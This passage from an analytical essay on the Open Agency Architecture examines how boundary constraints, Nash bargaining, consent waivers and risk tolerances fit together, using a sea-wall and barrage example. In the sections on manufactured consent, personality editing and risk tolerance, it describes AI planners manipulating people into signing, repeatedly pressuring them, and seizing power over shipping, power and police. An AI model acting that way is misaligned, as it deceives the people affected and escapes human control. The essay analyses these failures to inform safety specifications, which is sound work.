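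Removing every preference about other people would still not guarantee that a Pareto improvement exists. Two sects might each believe that a superintelligence must build its temple on the same hill, and each might prefer no superintelligence to one that builds the other's temple. No plan satisfies both sects, even though neither wants to hurt anybody.

A commenter on the CEV post asked why the designers shouldn't simply exclude fanatics. The commenter worried that building in a morality would make agreement harder, and might even lead to war over the AI's goals, but thought fanatics were unpopular enough to exclude safely. Gregg would veto such a rule if he could, so somebody has to impose it before the bargaining begins. This brings back a value judgement that the bargain was supposed to avoid, though a much smaller one than a full account of human values, since most people can probably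 accept that one person's agony should not count as another's benefit.

*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes Critch, who aims to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. A solver could ignore every preference about what happens inside somebody else's boundary, which might seem more neutral because nobody has to judge whether the preference is hostile. That would exclude Gregg's wish for Ann to suffer, but also her mother's wish for her to recover. To keep the mother's wish, somebody has to judge that it is kind and that Gregg's is cruel.

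## Can a hard constraint and a Pareto-optimal bargain be combined?

Together, the boundary constraint and the bargain form one optimisation problem. The solver looks for the plan π, or the lottery over plans, that maximises

(u₁(π) − d₁) × (u₂(π) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(π) − dₙ)

subject to the condition that

P(sⱼ < −θ) ≤ ε for every protected party j and every distribution P in the credal set.

The product covers the n stakeholders in the bargain, where uᵢ is what party i expects from the plan and dᵢ is what it gets without a deal. The condition covers everyone whose boundary the specification protects, and this group may differ from the stakeholders in the bargain. Party j's violation score is sⱼ, a score below −θ counts as a violation, and ε is the tolerance. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each plan either certainly violates a boundary or certainly doesn't, that a lottery can include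 only permitted plans, and that everyone gets 0 without a deal.

The constraint is "hard" because no gain can offset a violation. A softer rule might halve the product of the gains for each home that a plan floods. A plan that flooded one home and gave Port 7 and Farms 5 would score 17.5 and lose to the lottery between Wall and Reservoir, which scores about 20.2. But if the plan gave Port 9, it would score 22.5 and win.

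### What the constraint adds

Suppose engineers propose a Barrage across the river mouth that keeps out storm surges and sends river water over Household's land instead of over the farms. Suppose too that Household's boundary protects this land. A second version of the plan compensates Household.

| Plan | Port | Farms | Household | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 8 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Reservoir | 2 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
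| Barrage | 7 | 5 | −3 | No |
| Barrage with compensation | 6 | 4 | 2 | No |

We set compensation aside for now. If Household is not a party to the bargain, the product does not include its loss. The Barrage gives Port and Farms a product of 35, and each gains more from it than from the lottery, so only the constraint stops them from choosing it.

Household would be worse off under the Barrage than with no deal, so if Household has a seat, the bargain can't select that plan. The bargain won't include the Barrage in a lottery either. Each percentage point of probability given to the Barrage cuts Household's expected gain by 4 per cent and raises Port's and Farms' by only about 0.3 per cent each, so the product of the three gains falls. With these three parties, the constraint doesn't change the outcome.

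A seat protects Household less well when more parties join. Suppose there are seven harbour companies and seven groups of landowners, with the same preferences as Port and Farms and each with its own factor in the product. Each percentage point of probability given to the Barrage raises fourteen factors by about 0.3 per cent each, which together outweigh the 4 per cent fall in Household's factor. The Nash solution gives the Barrage a probability of about 2.4 per cent. With fifty of each, the probability is about 22 per cent, and Household's expected gain is still slightly positive even though the Barrage would flood its land.

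Someone else might also bargain on Household's behalf. Suppose a district council represents Household and nine other families, and the Barrage would bring each of the nine a gain of 3 and Household a loss of 3. If the council reports the average across the ten families, it values the Barrage at 2.4 and the other plans at 1. The bargain then selects the Barrage, and no party to the bargain objects.

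Household could accept the Barrage by mistake. If its own world-model wrongly predicts that the land will stay dry, it may report a gain. A boundary check that uses the jointly reviewed model could catch the error.

The constraint therefore helps people most when they are absent or badly represented. It protects them from violations but does not give them a share of the benefits. If Household had no seat, and Port and Farms could save money with a wall that left Household's gain at 0 instead of 1, Port and Farms would have no reason to reject that wall.

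### When everyone prefers a forbidden plan

Now suppose Port and Farms offer to move Household to better land and compensate it. The compensated Barrage gives (6, 4, 2), while the best permitted lottery gives about (5.5, 3.67, 1), so all three parties prefer the Barrage. But the water still covers the same land, so the violation score is unchanged and the checker rejects the plan. Household, the party the constraint is meant to protect, gets about 1 instead of 2.

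The permitted lottery is still a Pareto improvement because it leaves everyone better off than no deal would, so it fits the aim of fair Pareto improvements in *A list of core AI safety problems*. But the 2022 design requires the solver's choice to be Pareto-optimal, and the lottery is Pareto-optimal only in the weaker sense that no *permitted* plan is better for everyone.

Economists have studied this kind of conflict since Sen (1970) showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even a very small amount of personal liberty can clash with the Pareto principle. Under that principle, if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Under Sen's liberal condition, some choices belong to one person. For example, if you want pink walls at home, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer white.

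Sen's best-known example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let an impressionable neighbour do so. The neighbour would enjoy reading it, but would rather the prude had to.

- Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is the prude's business, so "nobody" beats "the prude".
- Whether the neighbour reads it or nobody does is the neighbour's business, so "the neighbour" beats "nobody".
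- Both of them prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it, so "the prude" beats "the neighbour".

Each option loses to another, so there is no best choice. Sen proved that no rule can avoid this for every possible set of preferences if it respects unanimous preferences and lets at least two people each decide between one pair of options. He required only that every finite set of options have a best member, not that the group's ranking be transitive.

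Geist (2009), in lecture slides with the same title as Sen's article, divides the proof into three cases. If both people have the final say over the same pair, they can disagree. If their pairs share one option, the book example applies. If the pairs share none, there are four options, w, x, y and z, and we can suppose the first person decides between x and y and the second between z and w. If the first ranks them w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x, the result is another cycle, in which x beats y because the first person says so, y beats z because both agree, z beats w because the second person says so, and w beats x because both agree.

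*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to AI models trained on human feedback. Its example has two raters and three possible outputs about whether a political party is fascist. This example fits the theorem less well than the book does, because what a model tells its users about a party is hardly a private matter for either rater.

The OAA avoids Sen's cycle by applying the constraint first, an order Robert Nozick proposed in reply to Sen. *Paretian Efficiency, Rawlsian Justice and the Nozick Theory of Rights* (Mezzetti, 1987) quotes Nozick as writing that rights "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made" rather than rank social outcomes. In the book example, the prude exercises his right not to read the book and the neighbour exercises his right to read it. This outcome stands even though both would have preferred the prude to read it. Mezzetti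 accepts that Nozick's scheme can produce such results, which are not Pareto-optimal.

He also works out when rights and the Pareto principle do fit together. He divides each social outcome into one private feature per person and a public feature, such as a road or a park. Everyone chooses their own private feature, and the group chooses the public one. The result respects the Pareto principle if two conditions hold:

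1. Any combination of private and public features is possible.
2. Nobody cares about anyone else's private feature.

The book example breaks the second condition. Ignoring preferences about other people's lives, as Dworkin suggested, would resolve it, because the prude would have no say over what his neighbour reads. This wouldn't help with the Barrage, because Port doesn't care whether Household's land is wet or dry. That plan breaks the first condition, since engineers can't build the Barrage and keep the land dry. Mezzetti shows that a perfectly competitive market without side effects on third parties can satisfy both rights and efficiency, but a flood is such a side effect.

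*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) also separates rights from side effects, by letting one person decide between two options only when everyone else's utility is the same under both. It combines this right with a Pareto condition limited to outcomes that do not depend on uncertain events. The two are compatible if society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its treatment of uncertainty meets a further condition. The limited right would not settle the Barrage question, though, because Port and Farms also have a stake in it.

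The Barrage is closer to the theorem in Kaplow and Shavell's *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001). A non-welfarist method gives weight to something besides people's utilities, such as whether a plan crosses a boundary. The proof needs only one such consideration and does not depend on nosy neighbours.

Suppose Port and Farms adjust the payments until the Barrage gives all three parties exactly the utility they expect from the permitted lottery. A method based only on utilities ranks the two equally, but one that also considers boundaries ranks the lottery higher. Now suppose each party gets slightly more money under the Barrage. If the boundary-sensitive method responds gradually to money, a small enough increase won't change its ranking, so it will still rank the Barrage lower even though all three parties are better off with it.

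The assumption about gradual change is the continuity condition that Kaplow and Shavell (2004) restate in a reply with the same title. The boundary constraint meets it because extra money doesn't change whether the land is under water. The softer rule that halves the product also meets it, because its score rises gradually as people get richer. This rule can therefore also rank the Barrage below a plan that is worse for everyone, although a large enough gain will outweigh the halving. Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang questioned whether the result holds in general without strong assumptions, including transitivity. Kaplow and Shavell answered that their critics had still conceded the main point, that any particular society using a non-welfarist principle may come into conflict with the Pareto principle.

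These theorems do not determine which principle to limit or reject. Sen took his as a reason to doubt that the Pareto principle holds universally, while Kaplow and Shavell used theirs to criticise ideas of fairness that are independent of welfare.

A practical reason to favour the constraint in the OAA is that Household's gain of 2 is an estimate, which assumes that the compensation arrives. If there is a probability q that Port and Farms flood the land and never pay, leaving Household with −3, its expected gain is 2 − 5q. This is better than the 1 it gets from the permitted plans only if q is below 20 per cent. A ban on flooding protects Household without requiring anyone to estimate q. But this argument depends on Household's expected welfare, so it weakens as the estimates improve. If Household has already moved into its new house and has the money in the bank, there is much less reason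 to forbid the plan, especially if Household consents.

### Who writes the constraint?

Stakeholders were to have a say in the constraint as well as in the plan. ARIA (2024) invited proposals for work on sociotechnical integration, for which Dalrymple's programme set aside £3.4 million. The open problems included how to make decisions about specifications representative. The programme later funded six teams, whose backgrounds included economics, law and practical philosophy.

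If the stakeholders negotiate the constraint, they have a reason to rewrite it when it blocks a better deal, and it may fail the people who need it most. Suppose Port and Farms are deciding whose land to protect, and Household has no seat in the negotiation. Leaving out Household's land raises Port's gain from 5.5 to 7 and Farms' from 3.67 to 5, so both will vote to leave it out. If Household has a seat, all three will want an exception for the compensated Barrage.

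The outcome also depends on the rule for combining the prohibitions that stakeholders propose. If any stakeholder can add a prohibition, a fanatic can forbid every plan that spares heretics, but if every prohibition needs unanimous support, Port can block protection for Household's land. One compromise is to let each party write the prohibitions that protect its own boundary. This works when the boundary is a person's body, but not when two parties claim the same land.

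Agreeing on the constraint before engineers present any plans could help, because Port wouldn't yet know whether it would be building a barrage or living behind one. That would give it a reason to protect everybody's land. In the OAA, the specification comes before the search for a plan, but a shutdown timer also lets stakeholders change course. By the second round, Port would know where the water would go, so it might have less reason to protect land other than its own.

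If the designers fix the constraint instead, Port and Farms can't bargain it away, but the designers need some authority to impose it. Nozick would appeal to moral rights that exist before any social choice. In a comment under the 2022 post, davidad offered a historical argument for formal safety properties. He wrote that laws, which are increasingly formal bright lines around what counts as definitely bad, seem to have done a great deal to reduce bad things.

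Laws, however, get much of their authority from legislatures and courts that can change them. They also have exceptions, and many countries allow a government to take land for a public project over the owner's objection if it pays compensation. A constraint copied from such laws might well permit the compensated Barrage, while one based on Nozick's view of rights would forbid it unless Household agreed. Designers would have to choose between these constraints and justify their choice.

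### Boundaries as a way to identify the players

Boundaries might also help decide who takes part in the bargain. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple said he ultimately wanted them to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation. He took these three categories from Garrett Cullity's book *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*. The constraint deals with the first two, but a family that stays dry is still excluded from cooperation if others divide all the benefits.

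Dalrymple suggested using boundaries to find the humans in a world-model and then defining a cooperative game with those humans as the players. He wanted this to work even if the AI understood people's inner workings so well that it would more naturally treat them as "NPCs", the non-player characters in a video game, whose behaviour comes from the program. Otherwise, an AI that could predict Household's every move might model the family as it models the river, as something to plan around. He added that he hadn't thought much about this direction.

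If the idea worked, the two parts of the OAA would share a foundation, because the boundary that protects Household's land would also entitle Household to a factor in the product. In the three-party example, the bargain would then rule out the uncompensated Barrage even without the constraint, and Household would have some influence over how the parties share the benefits.

The other participant in the dialogue had similar ideas but argued that agents are sovereign only to the extent that an observer lacks information about their internal state. If an AI had a detailed brain scan of someone and could simulate it, the boundary would no longer hold. Critch's definition partly resolves this. It counts reading someone's mind as exfiltration, and so as a breach of the boundary, but the person's decisions still come from inside them, so an AI can be required to ask Household even if it can predict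 the answer perfectly.

We also can't tell from a boundary what the person inside it wants. An infant has a body to protect but can't submit goals to a solver, so somebody else has to speak for it, which carries the same risk as when the council spoke for Household.

Institutions create a different problem because they can split. If every company with a boundary gets a seat, Port could become two companies that each receive half its gains. Nash's rule ignores the scale of each party's gains, so each half would count as much as the original Port. The chance of Wall would rise from 7/12 to 8/9, as if Port had twice the bargaining power. People would still have to decide which boundaries come with a seat, and Port would have a reason to influence that decision.

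## Can people waive a boundary constraint by consent?

The compensated Barrage fails the boundary check even though Household wants it. Surgery raises the same problem. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a cancerous tumour. Cutting through the skin clearly violates a boundary, so without some rule for consent, an "overzealous boundary-protector" would stop the operation.

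An AI that only has to avoid violating boundaries itself could not perform surgery, but it would leave human surgeons alone. An AI that has to defend everyone's boundaries would also have to stop the surgeons, which would take away a treatment that cancer patients have now.

Dalrymple's remedy is Critch's idea of boundary protocols, which would let the patient open the boundary. The other participant in the dialogue understood Critch to hope that an AI could find the right protocol, follow it, and then cooperate safely with any other agent. Dalrymple thought this was roughly right, but the mathematics was still missing, and he hoped Critch could write down some indications of it.

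### A simple formal waiver

Let kⱼ(t) be the surprise, in bits, that the violation score assigns to what happens to party j at tick t. Without waivers, the score is −maxₜ kⱼ(t). A simple waiver changes it to

sⱼ(τ) = − maxₜ { [1 − wⱼ(t)] × kⱼ(t) }.

Here wⱼ(t) is 1 if party j validly consented before t to what happens at t and has not withdrawn that consent, and 0 otherwise. If an incision has a surprise of 20 bits and the patient consented to it, the incision does not change the score. If the surgeon also removes a healthy kidney without the patient's consent, the score falls to −20.

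Consent must come before the action it permits. Otherwise a planner could operate on someone and persuade them to consent during the recovery. Consent also covers only the person who gives it. If a volunteer agrees to catch a new virus, the scores of the people the volunteer might infect do not change.

Most of the difficulty is in the word "validly". Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, collects criteria from law and philosophy that cover the first three of these conditions, and a plan that runs for weeks also needs the last two:

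1. Information: the party's relevant beliefs are true and complete, and nobody who wants the consent has misled them.
2. Capacity: the party is mentally fit, is paying attention and meets legal conditions such as a minimum age.
3. Absence of pressure: nobody coerces the party or holds them in their power.
4. Scope: the consent covers this crossing, and not merely one like it.
5. Revocation: the party can change their mind until the crossing happens.

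Singh also requires consent to be visible, which helps a machine verify it because software can check a signature. But he points out that consent is a mental act as well as a communication, and a signature doesn't prove that the signatory understood the document. An AI could find out whether they understood by modelling their thoughts in detail, but that is exfiltration under Critch's definition, so checking for consent this way might breach the signatory's boundary.

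An outsider can more easily test whether a party was pressured into consenting. One possible rule is that refusing must leave a party no worse off than if nobody had asked. Suppose Port threatens to let the river bank decay unless Household signs. Household expected a gain of 1 from the permitted plans, and refusing would now leave it with less, so its signature doesn't count. The rule misses pressure that nobody applied on purpose. A family that has just lost its crops may accept almost anything, and Singh asks whether consent is right when it comes from somebody desperate.

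Revocation also needs limits. A patient can change their mind under local anaesthetic, but the surgeon still has to close the wound. If Household withdraws after Port has poured the foundations, Port loses what it spent. Lakin suggested in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* that someone who revokes a promise on terms outside the original agreement has stolen something from the other party. Including a final date for withdrawal in the agreement would protect both sides. Lakin also warned that consent does not always cancel a violation, but he did not say when it fails to.

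### Manufactured consent

Once consent unlocks better plans, a planner has an incentive to produce it. The search discards every version of the Barrage in which Household refuses, and it does not favour honest ways of getting the signature. One plan might include a clear explanation of the offer, while another might time the offer for the week after a flood, when the family is frightened. A third might involve asking every day. If Household has an independent 5 per cent chance of saying yes each time, the chance of at least one yes reaches 90 per cent after 45 requests.

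None of this need violate a boundary before the signature, since ordinary speech doesn't pierce one.

People already give worthless consent, even without a superhuman planner to persuade them. Singh describes the doctrine of "notice and choice", which Alan Westin made influential in 1967. Under this doctrine, a company tells people what it will do with their information and asks them to agree. People click "accept" because the terms are complicated and they have no power to negotiate.

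A specification could forbid manipulation, but somebody would have to define it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find that possible definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that each is hard to measure. They conclude that without an agreed definition and reliable measurement tools, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. The Barrage search could produce such unintended manipulation, since it can select a manipulative plan merely because the plan ends in a signature.

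Researchers can at least measure some of the effects of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 participants. In one condition, the researchers gave a model a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative cues. In another, they gave it only the goal. A control group made decisions from static information cards. The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative cues and, separately, how much participants' beliefs or behaviour changed compared with the control group.

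A similar comparison could test a consent procedure. Suppose 30 per cent of families agree to move after reading cards, and 80 per cent of similar families agree after talking to an AI. Then at least 50 of every 80 who agreed after the conversation would not have agreed after only reading the cards. The comparison doesn't show whether the AI misled those families or explained the offer better. It also describes families in general, so we can't use it to decide whether Household's own signature is valid.

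A partial defence against manipulated consent is to count consent only if the party's boundary was intact when they gave it. This rules out consent obtained through drugs or forged signatures, but not through persuasion. A stronger defence is to fix consent before planning begins. Household might declare that it will move for land of a certain quality and a certain payment, and the planner couldn't influence that declaration. But Household would be agreeing to a plan it has never seen, and the planner would look for the cheapest plan that meets the letter of the declaration. Advance consent also can't cover unforeseen needs, such as an operation for a tumour that nobody has found.

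Stakeholders in the OAA already review each actual plan before deployment. The certificate could prove that the plan contains no violation provided that certain named people sign, and the system could deploy it only with their signatures. This solves the problem of information, but rejected plans go back to the solver. If the solver keeps revising the plan until Household gives in, the review becomes another way of asking every day. Developers could also end up training the solver to write plans that people approve, whether or not they should.

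Dalrymple's technique of making the world-model agnostic about human behaviour would help here. If the credal set includes distributions in which Household refuses whatever the AI does, persuasion can't improve the worst case. The plan then needs a branch for each answer, such as the Barrage if Household signs and the lottery between Wall and Reservoir if it does not.

The best arrangement probably lets Household set minimum terms before the search, see the finished plan at the review with an adviser who gains nothing from the deal, and refuse once for the whole planning period. The planner could still exploit any information it has about how Household makes decisions, but it would have only one chance.

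### Rights that lapse

In 1974, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed alienable rights to resolve Sen's conflict between liberty and the Pareto principle. Under his scheme, a right has an effect only if its holder wants to use it. Household prefers the compensated Barrage to the permitted plans, so its right to dry land does not block the Barrage, and the conflict disappears.

Sen's book example needs a further rule. Suppose Bea has a right to x over y. Her right lapses if, after she insists on x, other people could use their own rights or make changes that everyone prefers to move society to some z that she likes no better than y. The prude has a right not to read the book, but if he uses that right, the neighbour will read it, which the prude likes even less than reading it himself. The prude's right therefore lapses and he reads the book, which both prefer to the neighbour reading it.

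Sen objected that when the right and the Pareto principle conflict, Gibbard always gives up the right. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that the right gives way only when its holder cares more about something else, and that a liberal should respect the holder's own priorities. He quotes the philosopher Brian Barry's view that liberalism protects a private sphere "against unwanted interference, not against use in trading with others". Sen also doubted that such trades would work, since the neighbour can't make sure that the prude actually reads the book. Chang calls this a practical problem that doesn't affect the ethical question. For an AI system that must carry out the trade, the practical problem matters just as much, though a plan could reduce it by delivering Household's new farm before the water rises.

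The more damaging reply concerns lying. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, uses an example of Gibbard's in which Edwin would most like to stay single, then to marry Angelina, and least like to see her marry the judge. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, then to stay single, and least like to marry the judge. The judge wants whatever she wants. Edwin has a right to remain single, and if everyone is honest, both he and Angelina stay single.

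Suppose Angelina falsely claims that she would rather marry the judge than stay single. She has a right to marry him, so if Edwin insists on remaining single, the predicted outcome under the scheme is her marriage to the judge, which he most wants to avoid. His right lapses and he marries Angelina, as she wanted. Edwin could respond by falsely claiming that he would rather she married the judge than him. The result would then depend on who gives way first. Krüger and Gaertner (1983), in *Alternative Libertarian Claims and Sen's Paradox*, show that people can also remove someone else's right by misreporting their own preferences in a modified version of Gibbard's scheme. They favour an approach based on what they call self-supporting preferences, which doesn't allow this.

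The scheme determines whether Edwin waives his right from what everyone reports, without ever asking him. The OAA's solver could do the same, because it has a formal statement of every stakeholder's preferences, but the example is a good reason not to let it. If a waiver required an act by the holder, Angelina's lie might still frighten Edwin into agreeing, but he couldn't end up married without his knowledge.

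Karni also shows that Gibbard's scheme violates a condition equivalent to the contraction independence that Nash required. If Angelina reports that she prefers the judge to staying single, Edwin marries her. If the judge then leaves town, Edwin regains his right and stays single, although the judge was never going to marry anyone. A planner could therefore remove rights by adding alternatives it never intends to use.

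### Three ways to protect Household's land

If consent can make the Barrage permissible, Household can ask for more than Port and Farms first offered. They each gave up 1 to raise Household from −3 to 2, so each unit they gave up was worth 2.5 to Household. The lottery gives Port 5.5 and Farms 3.67, and they could give up another 0.83 between them before both fell to those values. At the same rate, that would raise Household's gain to about 4.1. If Household insists on 5, the deal fails and all three lose.

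The solver could propose a price. If it treats the lottery as the disagreement point, Nash's rule gives Port 5.9, Farms 4.1 and Household 2.0, which is almost exactly the original offer. But Household can still refuse, so a waiver makes the Pareto improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Lawyers have a standard way to describe the alternatives. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish three ways for the law to protect an entitlement. Applied to boundaries, they give three designs:

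| Rule | When may the Barrage flood Household's land? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Property | When Household agrees, at a price it accepts | Household may hold out, or a planner may manufacture its consent |
| Liability | When Port and Farms pay a value that an outside body sets | The value may be too low, and Household can't refuse |
| Inalienability | Never, even if Household agrees | Everyone may lose a better plan |

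A consent waiver turns the original boundary constraint from an inalienability rule into a property rule. A liability rule goes further and gives up the idea that no gain can offset a violation, because anyone who pays compensation may cross the boundary.

Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law sometimes lets a public body take property without the owner's consent, at a price the body sets. They imagine a tract called Guidacres, with 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000. The 100,000 people of a nearby town would each pay $100 to turn it into a park. The park is therefore worth $10 million to the town, and the land is worth $8 million to its owners. But each owner has a reason to demand more than $10,000, hoping to get a share of the $2 million difference, and if enough of them do, the sale fails. It can also fail if townspeople pretend not to want a park so that others will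 pay for it. A public body can avoid both problems by setting the price of the land and taxing the townspeople to pay for it.

A liability rule may also set the wrong price. An owner who asks for $12,000 when the neighbours sold for $10,000 may be holding out, or may love the place. Suppose Household is so attached to its land that flooding would make it worse off by 6 instead of 3. Compensation worth 5 would then leave it at −1, and under the rule it would have to accept.

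Calabresi and Melamed expect the law to mix the rules. An owner may need to agree before a neighbour can buy their house, but not before the state takes it for a road, and a sale may be void if the owner was drunk. Designers could likewise use a liability rule for farmland and a property rule for bodies. They could also bar the most serious waivers, so that a planner would gain nothing by manufacturing consent to them. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the sirens would persuade him, and Household might similarly prefer a boundary that it cannot waive while a very persuasive planner wants its land.

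### Consent by groups

An institution can reasonably waive its own boundary without waiving the boundaries inside it. A government might let an AI-run vaccination programme into the country, which waives the national border, while each resident still decides whether to accept the injection. This doesn't work for a plan that can only affect everyone or no one, such as cooling the planet, because somebody would have to waive the boundaries of people who have not agreed.

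One justification comes from John Locke, who argued that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. Singh recounts Hanna Pitkin's criticism that this makes consent empty, because people who refuse end up under the same rules as people who agree. Pitkin thought people should judge a government by its moral character instead. For the OAA, tacit consent would mean every resident had waived whatever the state chose to waive, so the constraint would no longer protect anyone from their own government.

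Requiring unanimous consent preserves the constraint but stalls almost any global plan. If 1,000 owners each have an independent 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is 37 per cent. If each of 8 billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is about 1 in 3,000. These figures assume that people answer sincerely, but anyone who knows that a single refusal will stop the plan can demand a large payment, like the owners of Guidacres, and fanatics such as Gregg and Jeff may refuse at any price.

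A majority waiver would let blocked plans proceed, but the constraint would no longer protect the minority. If 51 per cent of a valley's residents can waive everybody's boundaries, they can flood the other 49 per cent. The OAA already puts plans to a weighted majority vote before deployment, so a constraint that the same majority could waive would add almost nothing.

One compromise is a liability rule limited to minor crossings, such as low doses of a harmless water treatment. A large majority could waive the constraint for these crossings, with compensation for anyone who objects. The designers would need a second threshold on the violation score to separate minor crossings from serious ones, but they couldn't rely on the score alone because it measures surprise, not harm.

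Some of those affected can't consent. Parents agree to surgery for their children, but a parent who sells the family's land may value the money more than the child does. A guardian's consent should therefore count only if the crossing benefits the child, and somebody has to judge whether it does. A surgeon treating an unconscious accident victim has to make a similar judgement about what the victim would have wanted. Critch hoped to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, but consent on someone else's behalf depends on an estimate of what that person prefers, or on a view about what is good for them.

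In the 2024 dialogue, Dalrymple agreed that the boundaries he had in mind extend to some degree to animals and plants. Some proxy would have to be able to waive those boundaries, or a vet could not operate on a dog and engineers could hardly dig the Reservoir. The protection would then depend on how well the proxy represents the animal or plant, and a fish, for example, cannot object to a bad proxy.

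For future people, the result depends on the length of the plan. Suppose a plan runs for 20 years, and a chemical released in the first year will injure children born in the tenth. They can't consent beforehand, so the checker rejects the plan. If the injury comes in the twenty-first year, the checker misses it because the trajectory has already ended. A strict consent rule would therefore protect some future people more firmly than anyone alive today, but leave those injured after the plan ends unprotected.

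### Boundaries that nobody can waive

Some thinkers hold that people cannot give up certain rights, even by free and informed consent. Block's *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability* quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who defines a right as inalienable if its holder's consent is not enough to extinguish it or transfer it to someone else. The usual test case is voluntary slavery, which Nozick believed a free system would allow but most legal systems forbid.

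The revocation condition already rules out slavery contracts, because a slave who changes their mind has to keep obeying. It still allows kidney donation, even though the donor can't get the kidney back, because they can withdraw at any time before the operation and have no duty to give up the other kidney. Designers could therefore forbid permanent submission without forbidding every permanent change.

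The ability to withdraw consent offers less protection when the change is to a person's mind. Suppose someone agrees to let an AI edit their personality and can stop the process at any time. After the first edit, the AI has partly shaped the person who decides whether to stop, and that person may gladly continue. The consent looks valid at every step and nobody has withdrawn it, so the formal waiver gives a score of 0. To prevent this, a specification would have to make the ability to withdraw impossible to sign away and define what counts as damaging it, which again requires a definition of manipulation.

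## How probable may a boundary violation be?

Nobody can ask permission for every risk. If Port builds the sea wall, the wall might collapse in a storm and flood Household's home, or a lorry delivering the concrete might hit a stranger. The boundary constraint therefore includes a tolerance, the highest probability of a violation at which the checker may accept a plan.

### Why the tolerance can't be zero

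Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how an absolute prohibition should apply when someone isn't sure whether an act would break it. If any chance above zero rules the act out, the prohibition covers nearly everything people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which almost everyone considers permissible even though the driver might kill a pedestrian. The prohibition would hardly ever apply if only certainty ruled an act out, so the remaining option is a threshold in between.

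If the AI's plans were allowed no chance of violating a boundary, the only plan sure to pass would be to do nothing, since harm counts against the AI only if it wouldn't have happened anyway. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, Dalrymple accepts that people will never know enough to prove that no unlucky coincidence will lead to a catastrophe, and he aims instead for guaranteed limits on the probability of one.

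Dalrymple would also not try to make the probability of a violation as low as possible, because in an uncertain world an AI can always make a desired outcome a little more likely by gaining power. An AI told to minimise the chance of a flood in Household's home might finish the wall and then take control of the shipping, the power supply and the local police in case any of them got in the way. Dalrymple would therefore cap the score at a reasonable probability, "e.g. 98%", so that a plan at the cap can't score higher by gaining more power. That figure is an illustration, and it would be far too low for avoiding catastrophes. With a new plan every week and a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each time, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 65 per cent.

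### What the sample specification counts

The sample specification in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) sets the limit at one in 10,000. In slightly simpler notation, it is

P( for some person v: Harmed(v, AI, ω) and not Harmed(v, nothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴.

Here ω is one possible outcome of everything outside the AI's control, such as the weather and mechanical faults. For each ω, the specification compares two runs of the world-model, one with the AI controller and one with a controller that does nothing. If anyone is harmed in the first run but not in the second, that ω counts against the plan. The total probability of such cases must stay below the limit. For example, a storm that floods Household counts only if Household would have stayed dry under the do-nothing controller, as when the builders dug up old dunes that would have stopped the storm.

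The limit has to hold across the whole credal set, so a plan can fail merely because engineers are unsure of the risk. Port might get its wall approved by paying for a better survey, without making the wall safer.

Comparing two runs of the same ω makes the specification stricter than it looks. An AI that halves a country's road deaths by rerouting traffic would fail, because in practically every ω somebody dies who would otherwise have lived. The reply to the paralysis argument that D'Alessandro endorses would accept the traffic plan, but it requires a different formula:

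P(Harmed(v) with the AI) − P(Harmed(v) if the AI does nothing) ≤ ε for every person v.

The traffic plan passes this test. So does a plan to kill one randomly chosen resident each year and use the organs to save five others, because it lowers everyone's overall chance of dying. The sample specification rejects the organ plan, as a boundary constraint surely should, but it also rejects the traffic plan. A specification that allows the traffic plan and forbids the organ plan also has to depend on how the harm comes about, for example whether the AI has picked out its victim before it acts.

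### Per person, per plan or per year

The sample limit of one in 10,000 covers everybody together, because the formula limits the probability that at least one person is harmed. If that risk were shared equally among eight billion people, each would face a risk of about one in 80 trillion. Misread as a limit for each person, it would allow 800,000 expected victims.

In the combined optimisation problem, the condition P(sⱼ < −θ) ≤ ε applied to each protected party separately. Such limits can sound much safer than they are, since a tolerance of one in a billion per person per year allows an expected eight violations a year among eight billion people.

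A limit for each decision has a similar problem. With a tolerance of one in a million and a million independent decisions, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

If the decisions are not independent, the chance of any violation may be much lower, but the consequences can be worse. For example, if all million decisions depend on the same sensor, there might be only a one-in-a-million chance that it fails, but a failure would cause a million violations at once. The expected number of violations is one whether or not the decisions are independent.

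The sample specification also has no unit of time, so its limit applies to each deployment, however long it lasts. A 15-year plan could have at most a one in 10,000 chance of harming someone. A series of week-long plans, each just within the same limit, could have a 7.5 per cent chance over the same period. If each narrow policy lasted a minute and had its own limit, a continuous sequence of them would permit about 53 expected violations a year. With a fixed limit per plan, the short shutdown timers meant to make the system safer also increase the total risk allowed.

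### Limits in aviation and industry

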